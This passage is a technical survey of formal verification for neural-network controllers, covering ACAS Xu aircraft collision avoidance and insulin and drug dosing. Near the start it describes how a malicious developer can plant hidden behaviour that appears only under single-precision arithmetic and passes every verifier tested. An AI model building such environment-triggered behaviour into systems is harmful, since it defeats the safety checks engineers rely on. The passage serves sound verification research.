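Most verifiers for ReLU networks reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed controller usually computes in floating-point arithmetic. This rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision with downward rounding. Computed from left to right, it gives 0 because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from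 run to run, so a single input can have several possible outputs.

This difference can invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then took the changed image that came closest to being misclassified and varied its pixels by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. This produced misclassified images within the region MIPVerify had certified as safe, for several implementations on both CPUs and GPUs.

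Those failures lie extremely close to the decision boundary, but a malicious developer can cause much larger ones. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behavior that appears only in a particular computing environment. A neuron that could detect single precision is

max(0, 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴))

In exact arithmetic, the neuron outputs 0 and the controller behaves as verified. In single precision, the sum in brackets is 0, so the neuron outputs 1, which can cause the next layer to select the wrong action. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to such attacks. Running a verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it still analyzes the real-valued network rather than the deployed one.

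For an honestly trained controller, an engineer can bound the rounding error and prove the specification with a margin. Adding n numbers in single precision, in any order, produces an error of at most about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of their absolute values)

For 50 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this error bound is about 0.0003. The engineer can carry such bounds through the layers and require the verified output to clear its limit by more than the total error bound. The same calculation would flag the malicious neuron, since its error bound is larger than its output. But in a deep network, the total bound may be too large to be useful.

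Another option is to verify the code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to complete networks. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

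Rounding can make even a single function behave differently in code than in exact arithmetic. The activation function x/(|x| + 1) should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids most of these problems, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. Binarized networks have the same advantage if the deployed code compares each sum of bits with a whole-number threshold. If the code instead computes batch normalization in floating point, rounding could still flip a neuron whose value is very close to zero.

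### Where each method can go wrong

The table compares the kinds of error that can affect each method. The SAT and counting columns refer to binarized networks, and the ReLU columns refer to real-valued ones.

| Source of error | SAT check | ReLU verifier | Exact count | ApproxMC | CountingProVe on ReLU | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | no | no | only with Ganak | yes | yes | yes |
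| Rounding in the encoding or calculation | thresholds | bounds | thresholds, weights | thresholds, weights | bounds | no |
| Floating-point code differs from the model | avoidable | yes | avoidable | avoidable | yes | no, if it runs the deployed code |
| Discretized inputs | false alarms only | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Solver bugs | yes, unless certified | yes | yes, unless certified | yes, unless certified | yes | no |
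| Wrong input probabilities | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong specification | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

More computation reduces random error but none of the others.

Rounding errors in the encoding can change a neuron's threshold. If the exact threshold is 2 but a floating-point calculation produces 2.0000000000000004, the encoder rounds it up to 3. The formula then describes a different network, and a certificate based on that formula would still pass. Computing the thresholds with exact fractions prevents this. Underflow and rounded weights can also make weighted counts inexact.

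Discretizing the inputs can hide violations. Suppose a real-valued controller with one input between 0 and 1 fails only when the input is between 0.004 and 0.006. A grid with steps of 0.01 contains none of these points, so a count over the grid is zero, while a verifier that covers the whole interval can find the violation. In a binarized network, a SAT check covers every bit pattern, so it cannot miss a violating pattern that occurs in practice, though it may also report one that no sensor reading produces.

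None of the methods can detect a wrong specification. For example, if the precondition should cover intruders up to 5,000 meters away but the sensor reports distance in feet, a proof that uses 5,000 as the bound covers only the nearest 1,524 meters. A solver, a counter and a certificate checker would all accept the formula, because it is well formed even though it describes the wrong region.

### Why a proof covers every input distribution

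Wrong input probabilities affect counts but not proofs. Let V be the set of violating inputs, and let D be the distribution of inputs in service, all of which meet the precondition. The failure probability is D(V), the total probability of the inputs in V.

If V is empty, the failure probability D(V) is zero for every distribution D, so it stays zero even if traffic patterns change or two sensors start failing together. If V contains even one input, a distribution that always produces that input makes the failure probability 100%. A "satisfiable" verdict is therefore compatible with any failure probability from 0% to 100%, and a weighted count gives the probability for only one distribution.

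A count can still provide a bound for other distributions if they don't differ too much from the assumed one. Suppose no input is more than r times as likely in service as the engineer assumed. Adding up the probabilities of all violations gives

actual failure probability ≤ r × calculated failure probability

For controller A, the calculation that assumed independent detectors gave a missed-alert rate of 1%. If the detectors always fail together, the probability that both are silent rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and no other combination becomes more than ten times as likely. So r = 10, and the actual rate is at most 10%, which is also its exact value in this case.

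For an unweighted count, r can be very large. Suppose a controller has 100 input bits and a violation rate of 10⁻⁹. If all inputs that occur in service come from one millionth of the input space and are equally likely there, r = 10⁶, and the failure probability in service could be as high as 0.1%. To guarantee 10⁻⁹ in service, the violation rate would have to be at most 10⁻¹⁵. An approximate counter can estimate rates this low, but the engineer still needs evidence for the value of r.

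Rounding can undermine a proof about a ReLU network more easily than a count of its violations. A single input that fails only in floating-point code makes the claim "no violations" false but changes the count by just one. If such inputs are rare under the assumed distribution, the calculated failure rate is still nearly correct.

A proof also covers only inputs that meet the precondition. If 0.1% of the inputs in service do not meet it, the proof guarantees only that the overall failure rate is at most 0.1%.

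## Aircraft collision avoidance: from single decisions to whole encounters

The proofs and counts described so far concern single decisions, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. The difference matters for the ACAS Xu networks, which earlier sections used only as a benchmark. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing.

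### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu originally used a lookup table rather than a neural network. To build the table, engineers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. They then used dynamic programming to score every action in every state, so the aircraft could look up the best action.

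The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a thinned-out version with 120 million states and five scores for each. Even this needed over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. They estimate that anything under 120 MB would run on existing hardware, and their neural network approximates the table in 2.4 MB.

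With an ordinary loss function, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A loss function that penalizes errors more heavily when they could change the best action raised this to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network still did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, which removes artifacts of the table. Requiring the network to agree with the table would therefore be a poor specification, because some violations would be improvements.

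A later version, which Katz and colleagues verified in *Reluplex* (2017), consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and outputs five scores. One is for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, and the others are for weak and strong turns to the left and right, at 1.5° and 3° per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

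### Property φ2

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft using the system. It applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft using the system is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more.

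Few unmanned aircraft will meet this precondition, because 1,145 feet per second is above the speed of sound at sea level. By volume, the precondition covers about 0.02% of the networks' input range. The postcondition is also weak. A network that ranks "clear of conflict" fourth out of five satisfies φ2 but still issues a turn advisory for a slow intruder 17 km away.

Even so, most of the networks violate φ2. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it was run on, and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports 34 violating networks. Rounding may explain the difference, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and its developers did not guarantee soundness.

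Katz and colleagues considered these violations acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so an aircraft already turning may get another turn advisory even if the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues left out the nine networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", although later competitions tested φ2 on all 45, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). The explanation can't apply to those nine, because they would repeat "clear of conflict". At least one of them also seems to violate φ2, since ProbStar's lower bound on the failure probability of network 1-6 was 0.28%.

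The engineers responded differently to a violation of φ8. This property says that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network must either repeat that advisory or advise "clear of conflict". The violation contradicted the original table and confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, so they planned to retrain the network. The solver returned "satisfiable" for both properties, so the engineers needed knowledge of the system to decide which violation to fix.

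### What one violation does in flight

A violation of φ2 cannot cause a collision by itself. The two aircraft approach each other at no more than about 1,260 feet per second, so at least 44 seconds remain before they could collide. If the system makes one decision per second, it has more than 40 further chances to correct the mistake.

But the mistake may be harmful. A one-second weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5°. At 1,200 feet per second, this shifts its position 44 seconds later by about 1,380 feet. A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, so one second of turning, if uncorrected, could cause or prevent one. The tendency to repeat advisories makes a longer turn more likely, and a 40-second strong turn would change the heading by 120°.

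ACAS Xu also runs the network more than once to choose an advisory. Because sensors are imperfect, it represents the situation as several weighted possible states and averages each advisory's score over them. A property can hold in every state but fail for the averaged scores.

An example is property φ3, which Reluplex proved for all 42 networks it was run on. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the best score when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The following scores are invented. Both states meet the precondition and have equal weight.

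| Advisory | Score in state 1 | Score in state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Weak left | **4** | 10 | 7 |
| Weak right | 10 | **4** | 7 |
| Strong left | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Strong right | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A turn has the lowest score in each state, as φ3 requires, but "clear of conflict" has the lowest average score, so the aircraft keeps flying straight toward the intruder. A property that names one advisory as the best doesn't have this problem, because if "strong right" has the lowest score in every state, it also has the lowest average.

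### Unrolling the closed loop

To find out whether the advisories prevent a collision, an engineer has to analyze the closed loop, which here consists of the networks, both aircraft and the sensors. If s is the current state, f(s) the advisory and d a disturbance such as a maneuver by the intruder, the next state is

s′ = g(s, f(s), d)

where g describes how the aircraft move. One could copy this equation once for every decision and ask a solver whether any starting state and sequence of disturbances leads to a collision. With 40 decisions, the formula contains 40 copies of a 300-neuron network, or 12,000 ReLU neurons, before it includes any flight dynamics. The dynamics add sines and cosines, which linear arithmetic cannot express exactly.

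The formula needs more than 12,000 neurons because each advisory determines which of five networks makes the next decision. It must include all five networks from the second decision onward, which gives 300 + 39 × 1,500 = 58,800 neurons. The solver could instead treat each sequence of advisories separately, but there are up to 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸, sequences.

If a solver returned "unsatisfiable", that would prove only that no collision could occur within 40 decisions. A weighted count of the same formula would be even more useful because, with probabilities for the starting states and disturbances, it would give the risk of a collision per encounter. However, the exact counting method for ReLU networks could not finish within 24 hours on a single copy of an ACAS Xu network.

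### Following sets of states forward

Reachability analysis avoids the large formula by handling one decision at a time. It starts with a set of states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, and repeats from that new set. If none of these sets contains a collision, the encounter is safe for the time analyzed. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN can compute such sets by treating the controller and the dynamics as one function and bounding its output.

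The computed sets can grow much faster than the real ones. For an aircraft in a strong left or right turn, the intruder's relative position rotates by 3° every second. A square of possible positions rotates without growing, but the smallest upright box around it has sides cos 3° + sin 3° ≈ 1.051 times as long, and the analysis rotates that larger box in the next second. After 40 seconds, rotation alone makes the sides 7.3 times as long, so an uncertainty of 100 feet becomes 730 feet. The analysis may then report a collision that cannot happen.

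Tools limit this growth by using other shapes, some of which they can rotate without loss. When a set crosses the boundary between two advisories, the tools also have to follow both possibilities. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues note that the bounds get looser as the time horizon gets longer, and that splitting the sets to tighten the bounds takes more computation.

### Proving safety for unlimited time

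Induction removes the time limit. An engineer looks for a set of states that includes all starting states and no collisions, and in which every decision leads to another state in the set. If such a set exists, the system never leaves it, however long it runs. The engineer only needs to check the network for a single decision.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use a car in a crosswind to illustrate this. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the center line with an error of at most 0.25. The network reads the latest measurement a and the previous one b, and changes the sideways velocity by c. Its specification is

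|a| ≤ 3.25 and |b| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |c + 2a − b| < 1.25

If p₀ and p₁ are the car's last two positions and w is the latest change in the wind, the next position is

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w

The specification makes c equal to −2a + b + r, where r is between −1.25 and 1.25. The measurement a is p₁ plus an error e₁, and b is p₀ plus an error e₀. Substituting these cancels the positions:

p₂ = −2e₁ + e₀ + r + w

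The absolute value of the right-hand side is always less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The next measurement is therefore within 3.25, so the precondition holds again. If the car starts at rest on the center line with no wind, it stays within 3 units of the line forever.

This proof works for any network that meets the specification, regardless of size. Engineers can use a neural network verifier to check single decisions and prove the rest with ordinary mathematics. The difficult part is finding a specification strong enough for the proof but still possible for a trained network to meet.

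A barrier certificate is a function B that describes a suitable set of states. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every collision state.
- From any state with B ≤ 0, the next decision leads to another state with B ≤ 0.

B can itself be a neural network, trained alongside the controller. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. A failed condition doesn't prove the controller unsafe, because a different B might work.

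These proofs have mostly involved small networks, like those in the cersyve benchmark from the 2025 competition. A certificate for ACAS Xu would have to cover 45 networks, each larger than these.

### VerSAILLE

In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, presented a way to reuse safety proofs from control theory. Their method, VerSAILLE, is based on differential dynamic logic, which can express and prove statements about programs that interact with a physical system described by differential equations. It works as follows:

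1. Describe the system together with a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state.
2. Prove that any controller that follows the envelope is safe for unlimited time.
3. Derive from this proof a specification for a single decision of the network.
4. Use a neural network verifier to check that the network meets the specification.

If step 4 succeeds, the safety proof also applies to the network. If it fails, the network has chosen an action outside the envelope. Such an action is not always dangerous, because an envelope may forbid some safe actions.

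The specifications from step 3 usually contain polynomials, since the distance an accelerating aircraft covers depends on the square of time. Most neural network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues approximate the polynomials with linear pieces, pass the linear problems to an existing verifier and check each reported violation against the exact formula. They also group the cases so that the verifier doesn't analyze the same inputs repeatedly. For collision avoidance, this reduced up to 39 trillion possible queries to about 19,000.

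They tested it on networks for a vertical version of ACAS X, which tell a pilot to climb or descend rather than turn. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and nine possible advisories. The control envelope came from earlier work that had proved it safe. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds before a near mid-air collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | First violation found after | Regions with violations |
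|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | – | 0 |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | – | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.5 h | 2 min | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.2 h | 5 min | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 h | 58 min | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 h | 22 min | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 h | 83 min | 5,259 |
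| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 h | 32 min | 7,846 |

In one violation, the network's advisory switched from a climb to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near mid-air collision followed six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

The two "safe" results hold for unlimited time, but they don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, which the analysis left out. When Teuber and colleagues included intruders that climb or descend, they found violations for these two networks too. Daggitt and colleagues note that the safety proof and the network check ran in separate tools, connected only by an argument on paper.

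The table also shows how much longer it takes to list every violation than to find the first. A network with more regions isn't necessarily riskier, though, because a region can be large or tiny. One could calculate each region's probability, as in weighted model integration, but the total would still describe only one decision.

### From a violation rate to the risk of an encounter

The alert controller A from earlier shows why a miss rate for single decisions isn't enough. With independent detectors, it fails to alert in 1% of the decisions in which an intruder is in range. Suppose an encounter consists of ten decisions. The table shows what happens if a missed alert makes a miss at the next decision more likely. In every row, each decision still has a 1% chance of being a miss.

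| Chance that a miss follows a miss | All ten decisions miss | At least one decision misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Correlation between misses raises the risk of a collision by a factor of up to 10¹⁸ if one alert is enough to prevent it, because all ten decisions must then miss. It lowers the risk if a single miss is enough to cause an accident. The 1% miss rate alone isn't enough to calculate the risk in either case.

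In flight, violations in successive states are normally strongly correlated, because distances and angles change only a little from one second to the next. Sensor faults can also last for an entire encounter.

The rate must also refer to states that occur in flight, which an unweighted count for φ2 does not. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents a method that can compute certain bounds for more realistic distributions, including Bayesian networks, a common form for statistical models of air traffic. This could give the failure probability for the first decision of an encounter.

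The input distribution for the second decision depends on the first advisory. A network that advises turning early leads the aircraft into different states from one that advises turning later, so the two networks need different input distributions even in the same airspace. Retraining a network also changes the distribution, which can make an earlier estimate of its failure rate obsolete.

Probabilistic model checking handles this by calculating probabilities over whole sequences of states. Let p(s) be the probability that an encounter now in state s ends in a collision. It is 1 if the aircraft have collided and 0 if they have passed each other safely. For all other states,

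p(s) = Σ (over next states s′) P(s′ | s, f(s)) × p(s′)

where P is the probability of reaching s′ after the network's advisory f(s). This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them all gives the risk for every starting state. No assumption about independent decisions is necessary.

In principle, engineers could do this for ACAS Xu on the same grid of 120 million states that the table uses. The result would be exact only for the grid, but real aircraft move between its points. Finer grids and more state variables quickly make the calculation too large. Marzari and colleagues' overview lists only two methods that give probabilistic guarantees over several decisions, compared with many for single decisions.

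In practice, engineers mostly test the closed loop by simulating random encounters, which includes correlations and the effects of the controller's own actions. Katz and colleagues mention 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work. If none had ended in a collision, the risk per encounter would be below two in a million with 95% confidence, provided the simulated encounters resembled real ones.

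### When the input is a camera image

ACAS Xu takes physical quantities as inputs, but for a network that uses a camera, writing the precondition is often the hardest step. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images from a camera on the wing. The requirement that the aircraft steer right when it is two meters left of the center line is easy to state. But the network's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show an aircraft in that position at any time of day and in any weather. The precondition for local robustness is simple, but it covers only slight changes to one recorded image.

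Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study a taxiing example in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. One network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the center line, and a controller steers by these estimates. They avoid describing the images by assuming that each estimate equals the true value plus an error within fixed limits. The analysis then assumes the worst error within these limits at every moment.

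Backward reachability analysis starts from the failure states and calculates which earlier states could lead to them. This avoids the growing bounding boxes of many forward analyses, but usually requires a value for every point on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the three state variables of the taxiing aircraft need a million values, and five variables would need ten billion. If the controller itself is a network, Lin and colleagues use a neural network verifier to bound its output, which can make the result too cautious. The guarantee also holds only up to a chosen time.

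The proof depends on the assumed error limits, which have to come from tests on images. Wide limits are easier to justify, but there may be no controller that is safe under them. If the limits are narrow, an unusual image may cause an error that exceeds them, and the proof then no longer applies. The engineer would need to know how probable such an error is during a whole taxi run. The errors are also correlated, since a misleading shadow can appear in many successive images.

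Another approach uses a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position and a few other variables. When this network is connected to the controller, the precondition can again be written as limits on a few numbers. A proof then covers only the images the second network can generate, which may not include the unusual ones that cause problems. Lin and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

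### What aviation rules ask for

For large passenger aircraft, guidance from the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a target of about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, or one per billion hours. The target for hazardous failures, the next most severe class, is 10⁻⁷. Different requirements may apply to unmanned aircraft.

A controller that makes one decision per second makes 3,600 per hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows each decision a failure probability of 10⁻⁹/3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. This per-decision limit is about right if decisions fail independently. It is also low enough if their failures are correlated, because the probability of at least one failure is never higher than the sum of the individual probabilities. If failures always lasted a whole hour, 10⁻⁹ per decision would be enough.

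Random testing of single decisions would have to cover about 10¹³ inputs without a failure to support this limit with 95% confidence, which would take about four months at a million inputs per second. Simulating encounters may take far fewer runs. If an aircraft were on a collision course once every 1,000 flight hours, the target would allow one collision in a million such encounters, and three million simulated encounters without a collision would support it. The result would depend heavily on the model that generates the encounters.

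However, aviation rules don't assign failure probabilities to software. A software error is present from the first flight and appears whenever the right conditions occur, rather than developing through wear as hardware faults do. DO-178C, the main guidance document for aviation software, defines five levels by how severe a failure would be. Each level has its own objectives for requirements, reviews and tests, and meeting them does not imply any particular failure rate.

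Learned controllers fit poorly into this system. Developers normally have to trace their code to requirements and, at the higher levels, show that their tests have exercised all of it. A neural network's code is mostly a few loops that multiply and add numbers, so a single test can run nearly every line. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and engineers can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

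By the end of 2024, neither the FAA nor EASA had binding rules specifically for learned controllers. The FAA had published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI, and EASA had published guidance for early applicants. A joint committee of the standards organizations SAE and EUROCAE was still drafting a machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace had also studied formal methods for machine learning.

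A proof that a network has no violations is easier to use under the existing rules than a violation rate. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests, although the proof would also have to account for rounding in the deployed code. Software approval has no comparable use for a weighted count, but the count could be useful in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which works with probabilities. For example, if a controller is known to fail only when two particular sensors fail together, engineers could include the probability of that event in the assessment.

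## Medical devices: insulin dosing and robotic navigation

A patient's response to a drug is harder to predict than an aircraft's response to a turn command. Engineers know the equations of flight well, and two aircraft of the same type respond in nearly the same way, but drug responses vary from person to person. Most claims about the safety of a learned insulin controller therefore depend on a model of the patient. Researchers have written specifications for surgical robots that need no such model, but these cover only single decisions.

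### A specification for an insulin controller

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that chooses the dose. *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) gives the normal range for blood glucose as 70 to 180 mg/dL. Below 70, a person may lose consciousness or die. Long periods above 180 damage the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart.

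Too much insulin is harder to correct than too little. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) points out that the pump can add insulin but can't remove it, and that commercial devices had no way to raise glucose. After an overdose, the patient has to eat or drink something sugary.

A natural requirement is therefore "no insulin when glucose is low and falling". Let G0 be the latest reading, G15 the reading 15 minutes earlier and u the dose that the network chooses. With illustrative thresholds, the specification is

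G0 ≤ 80 ∧ G15 − G0 ≥ 15 ⇒ u = 0

The property contains only linear comparisons between the network's inputs and output, so an ordinary verifier can check it without a model of the body. Sensor errors widen the precondition. If each reading can be off by 7 mg/dL, a true glucose level of 80 may appear as 87, and a true fall of 15 may appear as a fall of 1. To cover these cases, the precondition must be G0 ≤ 87 ∧ G15 − G0 ≥ 1.

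Choosing the thresholds requires a patient model. Dutta and colleagues assume that insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the bloodstream, so stopping the pump has no effect for the first 20 minutes. If glucose is at 80 mg/dL and keeps falling by 1 mg/dL per minute, it will reach 60 in that time. The patient's glucose can therefore become dangerously low even if the controller meets the specification at every decision.

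At this rate of fall, the pump would have to stop at 90 or above if the delay is 20 minutes, and at 100 if it is 30. Kushner and colleagues mention delays of up to 90 minutes, which would raise the threshold to 160, well within the normal range. A verifier can prove that a network respects any of these thresholds, but not which one protects the patient.

### Networks that predict glucose

Dutta and colleagues' system uses neural networks as the patient model, not as the controller. Each network takes the past three hours of glucose levels and insulin doses and predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Networks with only 16 neurons in two hidden layers had an average error of about 7 mg/dL, similar to the sensor's error.

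The system uses three such networks. One predicts the average glucose level, and the other two predict a low and a high level that glucose should rarely go beyond. A solver looks for a series of doses that keeps the low prediction above 70, the high prediction below 210 and the average close to a target. It uses a mixed-integer encoding of ReLU neurons like the one verifiers use, but it searches for safe doses instead of violations. The pump delivers the first dose, and five minutes later the solver starts again with a new reading. If no series of doses meets the limits, the controller relaxes the limits, and as a last resort it returns to the patient's usual background rate or stops the insulin.

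Dutta and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. With six virtual patients from a standard simulator, glucose stayed in the normal range 93% of the time, and 2% of the runs led to low glucose. With networks trained on data from 15 real patients, the figures were 69% and 2.7%. In these runs, a second network trained on the same data simulated the patient, so the test could miss any mistake that both networks had learned. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results look better than they would in reality.

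Kushner and colleagues found such a mistake. They trained several glucose-predicting networks on data from a clinical trial and checked a basic physiological fact: if everything else stays the same, more insulin must lower the predicted glucose. For two inputs x and x′ that differ only in that x′ contains more insulin, the specification is

f(x′) < f(x)

Networks trained in the standard way made accurate predictions but violated the requirement that more insulin should not raise predicted glucose. The likely cause is that patients take large doses just before meals. The meal then raises their glucose, but the data often don't record the meal, so a network can learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on such a network might give insulin to someone whose glucose is already low.

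Kushner and colleagues checked the networks by computing guaranteed ranges for their outputs. They wanted to find violations that are likely to occur in use, so their aim is closer to weighted counting than to checking whether any violation exists. They also propose a training method that enforces the relationship with little loss of accuracy.

### Proofs that depend on a patient model

To prove that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL, engineers have to analyze the controller and patient together as a closed loop. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) does this for a rule-based controller that switches between preset insulin rates. It represents the patient with the Dalla Man model, a set of differential equations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of control algorithms.

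The Dalla Man model has more than 40 parameters per patient, some of which may change over time. Doctors can't measure some of its variables without radioactive tracers. For most patients, the only data are noisy glucose readings and a log of insulin doses, and many sets of parameter values may fit these data about equally well.

Singh, Basu and Das (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, handle this uncertainty with a control rule that does not need an accurate model of each patient. The rule is not a neural network, and it keeps glucose within set limits provided that meals and estimation errors stay within assumed bounds. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that checked a conventional insulin controller on a simulator with 30 virtual patients. Checking 24 simulated hours took 4.3 minutes. The controller became safe across all tested parameters after its designers reduced its response to high glucose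 by about a quarter.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) presents a learned controller whose insulin doses must pass a statistical check. A second network forecasts glucose, and a safety gate reduces or rejects a dose if the forecast minus a margin for error is too low. Such a margin typically comes from past forecast errors. For example, if 95% of them were below 25 mg/dL, the gate would require a forecast of at least 95 mg/dL to keep glucose above 70. In simulation, the controller reduced the risk of low glucose by more than 60% compared with other methods. However, a margin that covers 95% of forecasts overall may still be too small for a particular patient.

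The most complete proof for a learned dosing controller is for the antibiotic vancomycin, not insulin. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a neural network that doses the drug and a two-part safety proof, much like the one for the car in a crosswind. A neural network verifier can check a linear property of single doses, and a proof in the Rocq proof assistant shows that any network with this property keeps the modeled patient safe indefinitely.

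A simplified example shows how such a proof depends on the patient. Let c be the drug's concentration just after one dose, in milligrams per liter, and d the next dose in milligrams. If a fraction k of the drug is still in the blood when the next dose arrives, the new concentration is

c′ = kc + d/V

where V is the volume in which the drug spreads. To keep the concentration at or below 40, the network has to satisfy

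d ≤ V(40 − kc)

For V = 50 liters, k = 0.5 and c = 30, the dose limit is 1,250 mg. The specification is linear in c and d. If it holds for every dose, the concentration never exceeds 40. But in a patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly, k might be 0.7, and the same dose would raise the concentration to 0.7 × 30 + 25 = 46.

The engineer could allow for any k up to 0.8, which lowers the limit to 800 mg. This protects the patient with slow kidneys, but the patient with k = 0.5 would reach at most 31 and might get too little antibiotic to clear the infection. A wider safety margin can therefore harm patients, so the engineer can't just assume the worst case.

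### How an average hides a subgroup

The input distribution for a medical controller mixes many different patients, who vary more than aircraft of one type do. A weighted count over this mixture gives an average failure rate that may not apply to any individual patient.

Suppose 95% of patients respond to insulin in the usual way, and the controller gives them an unsafe dose with probability 0.1% in some risky situation. The other 5% are unusually sensitive to insulin, and for them the probability is 10%. The average is

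0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%

If the limit were 1%, the controller would pass, even though its rate for sensitive patients is 10%. A second controller with a rate of 0.8% for everyone would have a higher average rate but be more than 12 times safer for sensitive patients.

Engineers can avoid this by calculating a separate rate for each group and applying the limit to the highest. With a compiled formula, each further group requires only one more pass with new weights. If θ stands for the characteristics of a patient and p(θ) for that patient's failure probability, the requirement is

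p(θ) ≤ 1% for every θ

Checking it combines SAT solving with model counting, because the engineer has to search for any patient for whom the weighted count is too high. But the engineer has to know which characteristics matter, because they can calculate a rate only for a group that someone has identified.

Small sets of virtual patients can also leave out a subgroup. The simulator in *SENTIL* contains ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. If 30 patients were drawn at random, the chance of missing a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Because the three groups are the same size, a simple average gives children a third of the weight, regardless of how many of the device's users are children.

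### Choosing a colonoscopy policy by yes-or-no answers

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera through the colon. The procedure can be painful and in rare cases tears the colon wall. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained networks to steer the tip of a robotic endoscope through simulated colons. The tip moves at 3 mm per second, and the network selects whether it turns up, down, left or right, or keeps its heading.

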